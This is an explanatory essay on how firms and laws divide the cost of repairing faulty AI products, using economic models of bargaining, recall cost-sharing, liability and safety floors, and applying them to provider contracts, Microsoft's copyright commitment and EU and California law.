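Ronald Coase gave a more hopeful account of bargaining in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). In one example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will build a fence whenever it costs less than the damage, whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, because the law affects only who pays whom. Coase also discussed what happens when bargaining is costly, as it usually is.

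The result depends on several conditions, and the supply chain behind the travel chatbot meets few of them:

- **Clear rights.** The parties must know who bears the loss if they do not reach a deal. A silent contract leaves them to argue about this first.
- **Everyone takes part.** The strangers who will receive forged confirmations do not yet know that they will be victims, so they cannot offer to pay for a filter.
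- **Bargaining is cheap.** Suppose a $100,000 repair would save each of 500 downstream firms $400. It is worth $200,000 in total, but if each negotiation costs $300, the talks alone would cost $150,000.
- **Each side knows what the deal is worth.** An application firm may exaggerate its retesting costs to get a larger contribution. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each hide their true value, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.
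- **The parties can enforce the deal.** A provider can see which version of a hosted model a customer uses, but it cannot see whether someone has replaced a downloaded copy.
- **The payer has the money.** A small firm may be unable to finance even a repair that would save it more than it costs.

Two large companies that share a model can satisfy most of these conditions because they know each other's business, can afford lawyers, and may need only one agreement. Any bargain they reach will still leave out people who had no part in negotiating it.

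### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked how the law should assign losses when people cannot easily bargain. He wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi wrote about accident law, but firms can use the same test when they draft a contract.

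Each application firm could check confirmations against its own booking records for $3,000. The provider could instead build a general filter for $100,000, but it cannot see the bookings, so the filter would also block some real confirmations and cost each application firm $1,000. The two methods cost the same in total if 50 firms are affected. With ten firms, the separate checks cost $30,000 and the filter costs $110,000. With 500, the checks cost $1.5 million and the filter costs $600,000.

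The party that can avoid a fault most cheaply may differ from one fault to the next, even within the same contract. A clause that makes the application firm responsible for "all outputs" can leave it with faults that the provider could avoid more cheaply. A better clause might make the application firm responsible for faults that depend on its own records and instructions, and the provider responsible for faults that recur across many customers.

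Calabresi also suggested that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the loss should fall on the "best briber", the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. A provider or cloud marketplace often fits this description because it already has a contract with each of its customers. It could offer all of them the same discount for installing a check, whereas 500 application firms would first have to find one another.

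### Sharing the cost of a recall

Carmakers have long had to split repair costs with suppliers whose parts they did not design. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) models a manufacturer and a supplier that each provide one component. Each can work to make its own design less likely to fail, but neither can observe the other's effort. The first failure leads to a recall of every unit.

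The total failure rate, Λ, is the sum of the two firms' failure rates. The chance of a recall during the contract is

1 − e^(−Λ)

If each firm has a rate of 0.25, Λ is 0.5 and the chance of a recall is 39 per cent.

The simplest contract gives each firm a fixed share of the cost. Like a revenue share, it produces too little effort. Another contract requires an investigation of every failure and charges the whole cost to the firm at fault. *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (Chao, 2007), an earlier version of the work, shows that this produces too much effort, even if the investigation is free and always finds the right cause.

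A firm can avoid paying for a recall without preventing it. Suppose a recall costs $1 million, the firm at fault pays for it, and the supplier lowers its own failure rate from 0.25 to 0.15. The chance of a recall falls by 6.4 percentage points, but the chance of one that is the supplier's fault falls by 7.3 points, because in some cases the manufacturer's component fails later and causes the recall instead. On average, the supplier therefore saves about $73,100, while the two firms together save $63,800.

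The paper proposes investigating only early failures. If the product fails before a cut-off date, the firm at fault pays everything. After that date, the two firms divide the cost in fixed shares without an investigation. For two identical firms, the best cut-off, as a fraction of the contract period, is

T = −ln(1 − Λe^(−Λ)) / Λ

where Λ is the failure rate at the efficient level of effort. With Λ at 0.5, the firms should investigate failures in the first 72 per cent of the period and split the cost of later ones equally.

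| Rule for sharing the $1 million | Supplier's own saving from the improvement | Joint saving |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays half | $31,900 | $63,800 |
| Firm at fault always pays everything | $73,100 | $63,800 |
| Firm at fault pays for early failures; equal split later | $63,300 | $63,800 |

These savings are calculated from Chao's formulas and exclude the cost of investigating. The selective rule brings the supplier's saving close to the joint saving, and the two are equal for very small improvements.

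Under a third contract, every failure is investigated, but the firm at fault pays a larger share of the cost rather than all of it. Chao and colleagues find that this contract can also produce the efficient effort, but selective investigation earns more for the manufacturer and the supply chain. The dissertation compares the contracts across 17,280 combinations of costs and failure rates, with the manufacturer choosing the terms that suit it best. On average, total costs were 0.76 per cent above the minimum with fixed shares, 0.39 per cent with selective investigation and 37.1 per cent with investigation of every failure. Fixed shares may therefore be good enough in many cases, although their worst result was almost 16 per cent above the minimum.

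Splitting the cost also helps when the firm at fault cannot afford all of it. In 2003, Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 vehicles to replace ignition coils made by a supplier, Bremi. The recall cost Volkswagen $83 million, about twice Bremi's annual revenue. Chao shows that firms can in principle still reach the efficient level of effort when a supplier pays only part of the cost, provided they set the shares correctly.

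A supplier may also know more than the manufacturer about how often its part fails. The manufacturer can then offer a choice of contracts. A supplier with a reliable part expects few recalls, so it will accept a larger share of recall costs, and its choice reveals how reliable the part is. But the manufacturer has to pay reliable suppliers enough to stop them from choosing the contract meant for unreliable ones.

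### Finding the cause of an AI failure

In April 2007, the battery maker Sanyo agreed to share with the computer maker Lenovo the $17 million cost of recalling 205,000 batteries. According to Chao, neither company knew at the time of the recall why the batteries overheated. They investigated in detail only after Lenovo wanted to divide the cost. Customers had replacements by then, so the investigation served mainly to decide how much each company would pay.

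An AI investigation would have to begin with better records than a faulty battery provides. For each disputed answer, the firms would need to know:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the standing instructions, conversation and booking records that the model received
- the filter versions and what each filter decided
- any outside tools that the model used and what those tools returned

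In the travel example, the marketplace and the application firm hold most of this information, while the provider sees none of the text. The contract would have to let an independent investigator examine the records without giving the provider every traveller's booking. It would also have to set how long the firms keep them. Deleting them after a week protects privacy but makes it hard to trace a fault discovered after a month.

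The investigator could then run the same requests again and change one component at a time. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, a single run proves little. Imagine that the forgeries began after the provider released a new model and the application firm rewrote its instructions. The investigator tries each combination 200 times and counts the forged confirmations:

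| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 2 |
| New model | 2 | 30 |

Neither change explains the fault by itself. Chao and colleagues' model excludes this kind of joint failure, which may be common in AI products. One way to divide responsibility is to average what each change adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Here each adds 2 forgeries if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, an average of 15, so the firms would split the cost equally. Economists call this average the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

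Two firms that are equally responsible for a problem need not both make repairs. If the application firm can restore its old instructions for $500 and retraining would cost $100,000, the instructions should change first. The provider could pay half the cost, $250. If the contract lets the firms choose a repair separately from deciding who pays, they can start work before they agree on how to split the cost.

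These tests are impossible if the provider has deleted the old model. The provider could keep a copy of each retired version for investigations after customers lose access to it. The firms would also have to decide who pays for the tests. If an investigation costs $30,000 and the disputed loss is $20,000, they should agree on a fixed split for losses of that size and investigate only larger ones.

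### Liability caps, service credits and suspension

Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer paid over an earlier period, often a year. Suppose the application firm pays the provider $120,000 a year and a fault costs the firm $500,000. With a one-year cap, the firm can recover at most $120,000, even if the provider was entirely responsible.

The cap weakens the provider's incentive most when a fault affects few customers. If a repair costs $200,000 and only the travel firm is affected, the provider would rather pay the $120,000. If ten firms of the same size are affected, the provider's capped liability rises to $1.2 million and the repair costs less. A fault that affects only one trade may therefore stay in the model, however much harm it does there. A cap based on fees also gives little protection to a customer that buys few tokens but uses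 them for something dangerous.

Cloud contracts often compensate customers for interruptions with a *service credit*, a reduction in a later bill. If the application firm spends $10,000 a month and is entitled to a 10 per cent credit after an outage, its later bill falls by $1,000. It may receive nothing for confirmations that the model forged, because the service was running normally at the time.

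A clause that credits customers for downtime can reward the provider for leaving a faulty model in service. If the provider owed 500 customers $1,000 each for taking the model offline to repair it, the shutdown would cost $500,000. Exempting safety shutdowns would remove this penalty, but the provider might then describe an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure. To prevent this, the contract could require a report on the fault before the exemption applies.

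The right to suspend service works faster than a claim for damages. OpenAI used it against FoloToy, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers after a government order. Suspension stops the immediate harm without settling who caused the fault or who should pay for it. The customer loses sales while service is suspended, which gives the provider the stronger position in bargaining over the repair. A contract can limit this advantage by stating in advance which tests the customer must pass to regain service.

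### Microsoft's copyright commitment

A provider can also use an indemnity, a promise to cover another firm's losses from certain claims, to get customers to install safeguards. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI services produce, and to cover resulting judgments, but only if the customer has installed the required safeguards.

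Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its Azure OpenAI Service to have their product instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement. They must also test whether it reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant problem they find, and keep a report of the results.

Other requirements depend on the product. A writing assistant must block both text that a filter recognises as protected and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A coding tool may show protected code with a note of its licence instead of blocking it, but the customer must then follow the licence. These requirements do not apply to products such as Microsoft's Copilots, whose safety systems customers cannot change.

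The condition addresses moral hazard. Suppose an application firm faces a 2 per cent chance of a $2 million claim, an expected loss of $40,000. Safeguards costing $15,000 would reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to $10,000. If Microsoft covered every claim unconditionally, the firm could skip the safeguards and leave Microsoft with the $40,000 expected loss. With the condition, the firm installs the safeguards to keep its cover. The total expected cost falls from $40,000 to $25,000, of which Microsoft bears $10,000.

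A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim must prove that it met all the relevant requirements, so Microsoft does not have to inspect every customer. This saves money on inspections, but a customer could miss a requirement and not discover it until somebody sues, whereas a yearly check would find the gap earlier.

When Microsoft adds a requirement, existing customers normally have six months from its publication to comply, but requirements for new services, features, models and uses can take effect at launch or afterwards, without the six-month period. A firm that moves to a new model therefore needs to check the conditions of its cover as well as the quality of the model's answers. This matters particularly on Azure, where automatic updates are the default.

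During the six months customers have to add a new safeguard, Microsoft continues to cover claims, and customers pay to build and test the change. Six months would be a long time to leave the old product running with an urgent fault. A shorter deadline would protect people sooner, but small firms that could not meet it might give up the cover.

Microsoft also makes customers bear the risk of using *asynchronous filtering*, a setting that speeds up answers by letting users see them before the filter has finished checking them. Since 21 May 2024, the commitment has excluded text that the filter later flags as protected. Flagged code stays covered only if the customer follows the cited licence.

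The same method could work for other safety updates. For example, a provider might cover fraud claims against any customer that installs a corrected version within 30 days. The copyright commitment covers only intellectual property claims, which often come from companies that can recognise their own work and afford to sue. Someone who lost $300 to a forged booking confirmation is much less likely to recognise that they have a claim or to be able to afford to sue, so the application firm has less reason to want cover for fraud claims.

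### The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Firms that cannot list every future fault can still agree on who will make the decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI tried this with a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and together defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a downstream product. Microsoft said they had followed the process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

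Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the companies needed to establish reliable habits before more powerful models arrived, although she did not consider this model a huge risk.

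The Wall Street Journal reported another disagreement, over the public launch of Bing's chatbot. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot too early, but Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft limited the chatbot's responses after it behaved strangely. This account does not show whether the board had approved the launch.

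OpenAI's own use of the board has also come into question. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that chief executive Sam Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Murati was asked about Altman's claim that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review, she said she did not believe he had been telling the truth. Murati gave this evidence under oath, but she now runs another AI company, and Musk, who brought the case, owns an OpenAI competitor.

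In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from actual control over the decision. The board may have had the right to review GPT-4, but Microsoft could put the model into Bing without waiting for the board. The companies could have made the board's approval necessary in practice, for example by encrypting the model and giving the board the key.

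Hart and Moore's objection to multiple vetoes would apply again to a board that could actually stop a release. If a new product were worth 100 to Microsoft and nothing to OpenAI, OpenAI could demand part of the 100 for its approval, and Microsoft would invest less in products that needed approval. But Hart and Moore were concerned with the partners' investments rather than harm to outsiders, and a second veto may be justified if it prevents a dangerous release. The companies could reduce this hold-up risk by agreeing on the tests in advance and requiring the board to approve any model that passes.

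Public accounts do not explain how the board votes, whether it still operates or who pays for repairs it requires. Microsoft also has its own review process, which covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). If that review finds a fault that needs retraining, Microsoft can refuse to offer the model on Azure, but it still needs OpenAI to make the repair.

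## Liability and minimum safety standards

A contract between a model provider and a downstream firm does not protect people who never signed it. The law can protect them through liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens, or through a *safety floor*, a legally required minimum level of safety. Both are harder to design when more than one firm could have prevented the harm.

### When two parties can take care

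In "Toward an Economic Theory of Liability" (1973), John Prather Brown analysed accidents that two parties can each make less likely. If one of them always pays for the loss, the other has no financial reason to be careful.

Suppose a fault in the travel chatbot could cost the application firm $1 million. The provider can test its model more thoroughly for $40,000, and the application firm can check the chatbot's answers for $30,000. The chance of the loss is 20 per cent if neither takes care, 12 per cent if only the provider does, 13 per cent if only the application firm does, and 4 per cent if both do. The total expected cost is lowest when both take care, with $70,000 spent on precautions and an expected loss of $40,000.

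| Who pays for the loss | Provider tests | Application firm checks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the provider | Yes | No | $160,000 |
| Always the application firm | No | Yes | $160,000 |
| The provider, but only if it did not test | Yes | Yes | $110,000 |
| The provider, unless the application firm did not check | Yes | Yes | $110,000 |
| Each pays half | Yes | Yes | $110,000 |

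In the first row, the application firm has no financial reason to spend $30,000 on checks, because the provider covers its losses. The third row is a *negligence* rule, under which a party pays only if its care falls below a legal standard. The provider tests to escape liability, which leaves the application firm to bear any remaining loss, so it checks too. Brown showed that the rule in the fourth row, which lawyers call strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, also makes both parties careful. The choice between these two rules still matters to the firms, because the provider's expected cost is $40,000 under the negligence rule and $80,000 under strict liability with the defence.

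Splitting the loss equally works here only because each precaution saves more than twice what it costs. If the application firm is checking, the provider's tests reduce the expected loss by $90,000. The provider's half of that saving is $45,000, which is more than the $40,000 the tests cost. If the tests cost $50,000, they would still be worth doing, but the provider would skip them. An equal revenue share discourages effort in the same way.

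A negligence rule does not depend on such luck, but it works only if a court knows how much testing is enough and can find out whether the provider did it. The rule also leaves some victims without compensation. If the $1 million loss fell on strangers rather than on the application firm, a provider that had met the standard would owe them nothing.

Steven Shavell's "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) adds that harm depends on how much people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose each conversation with a well-tested chatbot is worth 3 cents to the firms and their users but causes 4 cents of expected harm to strangers. Under a negligence rule, the firms would keep selling conversations because they have met the standard of care and don't have to pay for the harm. Strict liability would stop them by making them pay however careful they were. But full compensation gives victims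 less reason to limit their own risky activity, and Shavell found that no liability rule leads both sides to the right levels of care and activity.

### Prevention before release and repair afterwards

Brown assumes each party has one way to take care. A software vendor has at least two, because it can make a product safer before release and find and fix faults later. Lam (2015) argues in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* that this difference changes which liability rule works best.

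In Lam's model, the vendor invests first in preventing attacks and then in finding faults before attackers do. When it discloses a fault, skilled customers can protect themselves at some cost. Full liability makes the vendor pay for all the damage its customers suffer, but not for what they spend to avoid damage. The vendor therefore spends too much on finding faults, because it ignores that customer spending. It also spends too little on preventing attacks, because it expects to catch so many faults later.

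Suppose a provider spends $20,000 to find and fix a fault, and the application firm spends $50,000 to install the fix. If the fix prevents $60,000 of damage to the application firm, that firm gains $10,000 by installing it. But counting the provider's $20,000, the two firms together are $10,000 worse off than if nobody had looked for the fault. A provider facing a fine equal to the damage would still look for the fault, because it would spend $20,000 to avoid a $60,000 fine.

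If the fine were only 30 per cent of the damage, fixing this fault would save the provider just $18,000, so it would leave the fault alone. It would still look for a fault that could cause $200,000 of damage, because fixing that would save it $60,000. But a smaller fine also weakens its reason to prevent faults before release. Lam proposes combining partial liability with a legal standard for the work before release. If the regulator sets both correctly, the provider does the right amount of work before and after release, which no level of liability can achieve alone.

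Full liability would be enough if the vendor also had to pay for its customers' protective work, but Lam points out that the time customers spend on this work is hard to measure. An AI provider could at least pay a fixed sum towards each customer's retesting, which would give the provider a reason to catch more faults before release.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued informally in 2007 that software vendors should bear some but not all of the liability. Lam's model supports this view under fairly strong assumptions: that there is a single vendor, that prices play no part, that the firm, its customers and the courts can all see how much everyone has invested, and that the regulator knows the right standard.

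Customers also may not respond to incentives as they do in the model. Lam reports that after thieves stole personal data from ChoicePoint, more than 90 per cent of the people affected did not take up the company's offer of free credit monitoring and insurance. If people ignore free protection, bearing more of the loss may not make them much more careful. A business with engineers and a budget is more likely to respond to incentives.

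### How a weak floor can make a product less safe

Laufer and colleagues add minimum safety standards to their game, in which a provider and a downstream firm improve a product in turn and share its revenue. A regulator first sets a standard for the provider's model, the finished product, or both. A firm that would lose money by complying can refuse to take part, and then neither firm earns anything.

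In the table, the firms split revenue equally, and revenue per unit of safety and both cost parameters equal 1. The figures are calculated from Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 in the paper, which also works out the first and last rows.

| Floor | Provider's effort | Downstream firm's effort | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
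| Downstream 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Upstream 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A downstream floor of 0.4 lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The floor guarantees the provider that the downstream firm will bring the product up to 0.4 alone, so the provider does nothing. The provider saves the 0.0625 that its effort used to cost and loses 0.05, its half of the lost revenue, which leaves it 0.0125 ahead. The downstream firm loses most of its profit.

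With an equal split, minimum safety standards for the downstream firm reduce safety if they are set between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower standards have no effect. Higher standards raise safety, but the provider then does only enough to keep the downstream firm in the market, and the downstream firm earns nothing.

Laufer and colleagues call the fall in safety *backfiring*. They prove that in this version of the game, some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the provider's share is small. A provider with 20 per cent of the revenue was already doing little work, so it would save little by stopping, and only floors above 0.45 backfire.

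The firms might also renegotiate their split when the law changes. If they choose the split with the highest joint profit, the provider's share falls to about 40 per cent under a floor of 0.4, and safety stays at 0.5. Floors from about 0.44 to 0.5 still reduce safety. In the paper's own example, which uses this kind of bargaining and a floor of 0.49, safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. The large drop in the table therefore depends on the split being fixed.

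Safety floors on both firms avoid the problem because they hold the firms to a promise that neither would otherwise keep. With floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Even small floors help if they cover both firms. For example, each firm earns about 0.192 with floors of 0.26 upstream and 0.52 downstream. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

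But the two firms would ask for different regulations. A downstream floor of 1 with no upstream floor leads to the same final safety as the pair of floors, but it gives the provider 0.414 instead of 0.25 and leaves the downstream firm with nothing. A provider therefore has a financial reason to argue for regulating uses of AI but not the underlying models.

The paper also simulates 49,686 games in which the firms can invest in performance as well as safety. The floor again backfires when it is slightly below the safety level reached without regulation and falls mainly on the downstream firm. In further simulations with a floor only on the downstream firm, the provider invests only in performance and leaves safety to the downstream firm. This division of labour may be efficient for some faults, but it fails for faults that only the provider can repair, and the game does not include those.

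### Why Tsoy's floors do not backfire

Tsoy also adds safety floors to his model of one provider and several competing customers, and finds that neither an upstream nor a downstream floor reduces final safety. In the earlier example, five downstream firms paid a flat fee. The provider collected 156 training examples, and each firm added 7.5 of its own to reach a target level of 20. A downstream floor of 15 would change nothing because the firms already exceed it. A floor of 30 would make each firm collect 17.5 examples, while the provider would still collect 156.

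A downstream floor can also make the provider do more. Without regulation, if ten firms had the same target, the provider would do all the work, collecting 464 examples for a safety level of about 21.5. With a downstream floor of 24, it would collect 576, although the law would require nothing of it. These figures follow from Tsoy's formulas with the same costs as before and β equal to 1.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two papers to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on a revenue share before the provider starts work. If the downstream firm has to reach a safety level of 0.4 anyway, the provider's first units of effort do not make the final product any safer, so the provider earns nothing from them. In Tsoy's model,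 the firms agree on a fee after the provider finishes training. The provider's work reduces what its customers must spend to meet the floor, and it can charge them for part of that saving.

Changing only the payment rule in Laufer and colleagues' game stops a downstream safety floor from backfiring. In the changed version, the downstream firm keeps all the revenue and pays the provider a flat fee. They agree on the fee after the provider has done its work, and it splits the gain equally between them. Without a floor, the provider contributes 0.25 and final safety is 0.75. A downstream floor of 0.7 changes nothing, and a floor of 1 raises the provider's contribution to 0.33. This version still has quadratic costs and only one downstream firm, so neither feature causes backfiring by itself.

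Quadratic costs affect who suffers when a floor backfires. They make the last units of safety the most expensive, so a downstream firm that has to replace the provider's work spends more than the provider saved. In the table, the provider saves 0.0625, while the downstream firm's costs rise by 0.0975, from 0.0625 to 0.16.

In Tsoy's model, competition already makes downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, so a stricter minimum safety standard for those firms can reduce the industry's profit. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI.

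In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the upstream provider may cut costs without making the product safer. If the law required the provider with five customers to collect 400 examples instead of 156, the customers would stop collecting their own, and safety would stay at 20. The total cost would fall from 530 to 399. The customers would gain about 188, but the provider would lose about 56, so it would oppose the rule even though the industry as a whole would benefit.

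Tsoy also considers making the provider share liability for accidents. If the law only divides the existing liability between the firms, the provider raises its fees to cover its part, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. Additional liability has opposing effects because it makes safety work more valuable but leaves the firms with less profit to gain from using AI. This analysis assumes that the provider can bargain with each customer over both the fee and how much safety work the customer does, which a provider with thousands of customers on standard terms cannot do.

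Both papers are theoretical, so only evidence from real contracts could show which one better describes a given market. The answer depends mainly on whether providers can raise their prices after making a model safer. A repair in the middle of a long contract resembles Laufer and colleagues' game because the price is already fixed, while a repair shortly before renewal is closer to Tsoy's model. Where a law applies only to downstream firms, a researcher could therefore compare how much safety work providers do for customers whose contracts renew soon and for those whose contracts have years to run.

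Evidence would also have to show how well one firm's work can replace the other's. If a downstream firm cannot fix the model's faults at any price, a downstream floor means it must either persuade the provider to act or leave the market. Both papers also assume perfect enforcement. A small application firm that expects no inspection may ignore the floor, and the provider could not then rely on it to make up for missing work.

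### What the law required in December 2026

Three EU laws and one from California divide responsibility for faulty AI products in different ways.

| Law | Who must act | Who pays first | Who can recover the cost | Can a contract change this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody has to issue an update, but a manufacturer may be liable for harm if it does not | Whichever liable firm the victim sues | A firm that has paid, from other liable firms | Only between the firms |
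| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | The manufacturer of the finished product | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if its supply contract or national law allows | The update must be free, except for some custom-made business products |
| EU AI Act | The model provider for the model; the seller of a high-risk system for that system | The firm with the duty | The Act leaves this to contracts and other law | Firms can share the cost but cannot give up their legal duties |
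| California's Assembly Bill 316 | Nobody; it removes a defence in court | Any firm that a court finds liable | A firm that has paid more than its share | Only between the firms |

### Missing updates under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

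A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer can still save money by not supplying one, but it may then have to compensate people who are hurt.

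Suppose a talking toy bear runs on a rented model, and a child is burned after following its advice about matches. A court would have to decide whether bad advice counts as a defect, because the directive covers software but not mere information. If the court finds the bear defective, the toy maker is liable, and the model provider may be too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the family can claim the whole amount from either. If the toy maker is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer.

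If the provider had released a corrected model but the toy maker had kept the old one, the toy maker would be the more obvious firm to sue because it controlled the installation. The provider may still be liable if its model was already defective when the toy maker built it into the bear. A court may also reduce the compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update, which gives users a reason to take care, as in Brown's analysis.

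A firm that has compensated the victim can claim contributions from the other liable firms under national law. No contract can limit what the firms owe the victim, but a contract between the firms can affect how they divide the cost. If the toy maker pays €100,000 for a fault that was entirely the provider's, and their contract validly caps the provider's liability at €20,000, the toy maker bears the remaining €80,000. The directive also lets a small software supplier ask the manufacturer to waive its right to recover money from the supplier. This protects small firms that sell components to large manufacturers, but it doesn't help a small application firm that buys from a large provider.

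The directive combines liability with safety standards. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. This resembles Lam's combination, except that the victim is entitled to full rather than partial compensation.

Many of the losses in an AI supply chain fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, and only individuals can claim. A stranger who loses $300 to a forged booking confirmation cannot claim under this law because the loss is purely financial. An application firm cannot claim for lost customers or retesting either. Both would have to rely on a contract or on other national laws.

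### Free security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires updates, but only for flaws that attackers could exploit. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Their duty to fix exploitable flaws begins on 11 December 2027 and lasts for at least five years after a sale, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

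Manufacturers must supply security updates without delay and free of charge. Under the Act, they may agree with a buyer to charge for updates only when the buyer is a business and the product was made specially for it. Where it suits the product, updates must also install automatically by default, and users must be able to refuse or postpone them. For example, the toy maker could not sell a secure version of its bear as a premium subscription or leave parents to search its website for a patch.

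The Act covers software, connected devices, and the online services that the manufacturer designs or commissions for them. The bear is clearly covered, but a chatbot that people use only through a website usually is not. A general-purpose model that the toy maker rents from another company may not count as part of the bear. The toy maker would then be responsible for the finished product but unable to repair the model.

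Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with the risk in its own product. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation. The Act does not make the supplier pay for this work, so the manufacturer needs a contract or some other legal claim to recover its costs.

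A software manufacturer may limit repairs to its latest version if users of older versions can move to it for free and without extra spending on their hardware and software environment. This makes it harder for a seller to use a security flaw to push customers into a costly upgrade. The Act does not specify whether an application firm's retesting counts as extra spending. If retesting does not count, the firm could receive a free update and still have to pay $50,000 to test it.

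### Duties between providers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the word "provider" both for a firm that supplies a general-purpose model and for one that sells a finished AI system. An application firm can therefore be a provider under the Act even if it rents its model from someone else.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give downstream firms enough documentation to understand what a model can do and where it fails. Suppliers of the most capable models, which are classed under the Act as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Suppliers pay for this work first and can recover the cost only through their prices.

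A firm that modifies a model can take on some of these duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating the firm as the supplier of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. But fine-tuning that uses little computing power can remove a model's safeguards, so the threshold may not cover some of the modifications that matter most for safety.

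The Act sets stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If such a system does not comply with the Act, the firm that sells it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The firm must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The Act does not set a price for this help, so a model supplier could agree to assist with repairs and charge $40,000 each time.

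Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties include the requirement for a written agreement, so in December 2026 an application firm still had to negotiate this help without support from the Act.

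For now, the Act therefore puts more duties on model suppliers than on most downstream firms. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a minimum safety standard can backfire if it applies only to the downstream firm, while a standard for the upstream provider raises safety at the provider's expense. The comparison is loose, because the Act requires most model suppliers to provide information rather than reach a particular level of safety.

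Contracts cannot release a firm from its duties to the authorities, but some terms affect which duties arise. A firm that sells an AI system must normally cooperate with a customer that turns it into a high-risk one, unless the seller has clearly stated that customers must not do so. A ban in the terms of sale can therefore spare the original seller from helping with later repairs.

### California's rule for developers, modifiers and users

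Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (2025) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law does not require updates or set a minimum safety standard, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

Firms keep their other defences. They can argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than somebody else. The provider can blame the application firm's instructions, for example, while the application firm blames the model. Courts may need the same detailed records that firms would need to settle a contract dispute over repairs.

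Suppose the travel chatbot gives a traveller dangerous advice about malaria tablets, and she wins a negligence case. The jury awards her $100,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $60,000 for pain and suffering. It finds the application firm 70 per cent responsible and the provider 30 per cent. In negligence cases, California law lets a victim collect all of her economic losses from any responsible defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

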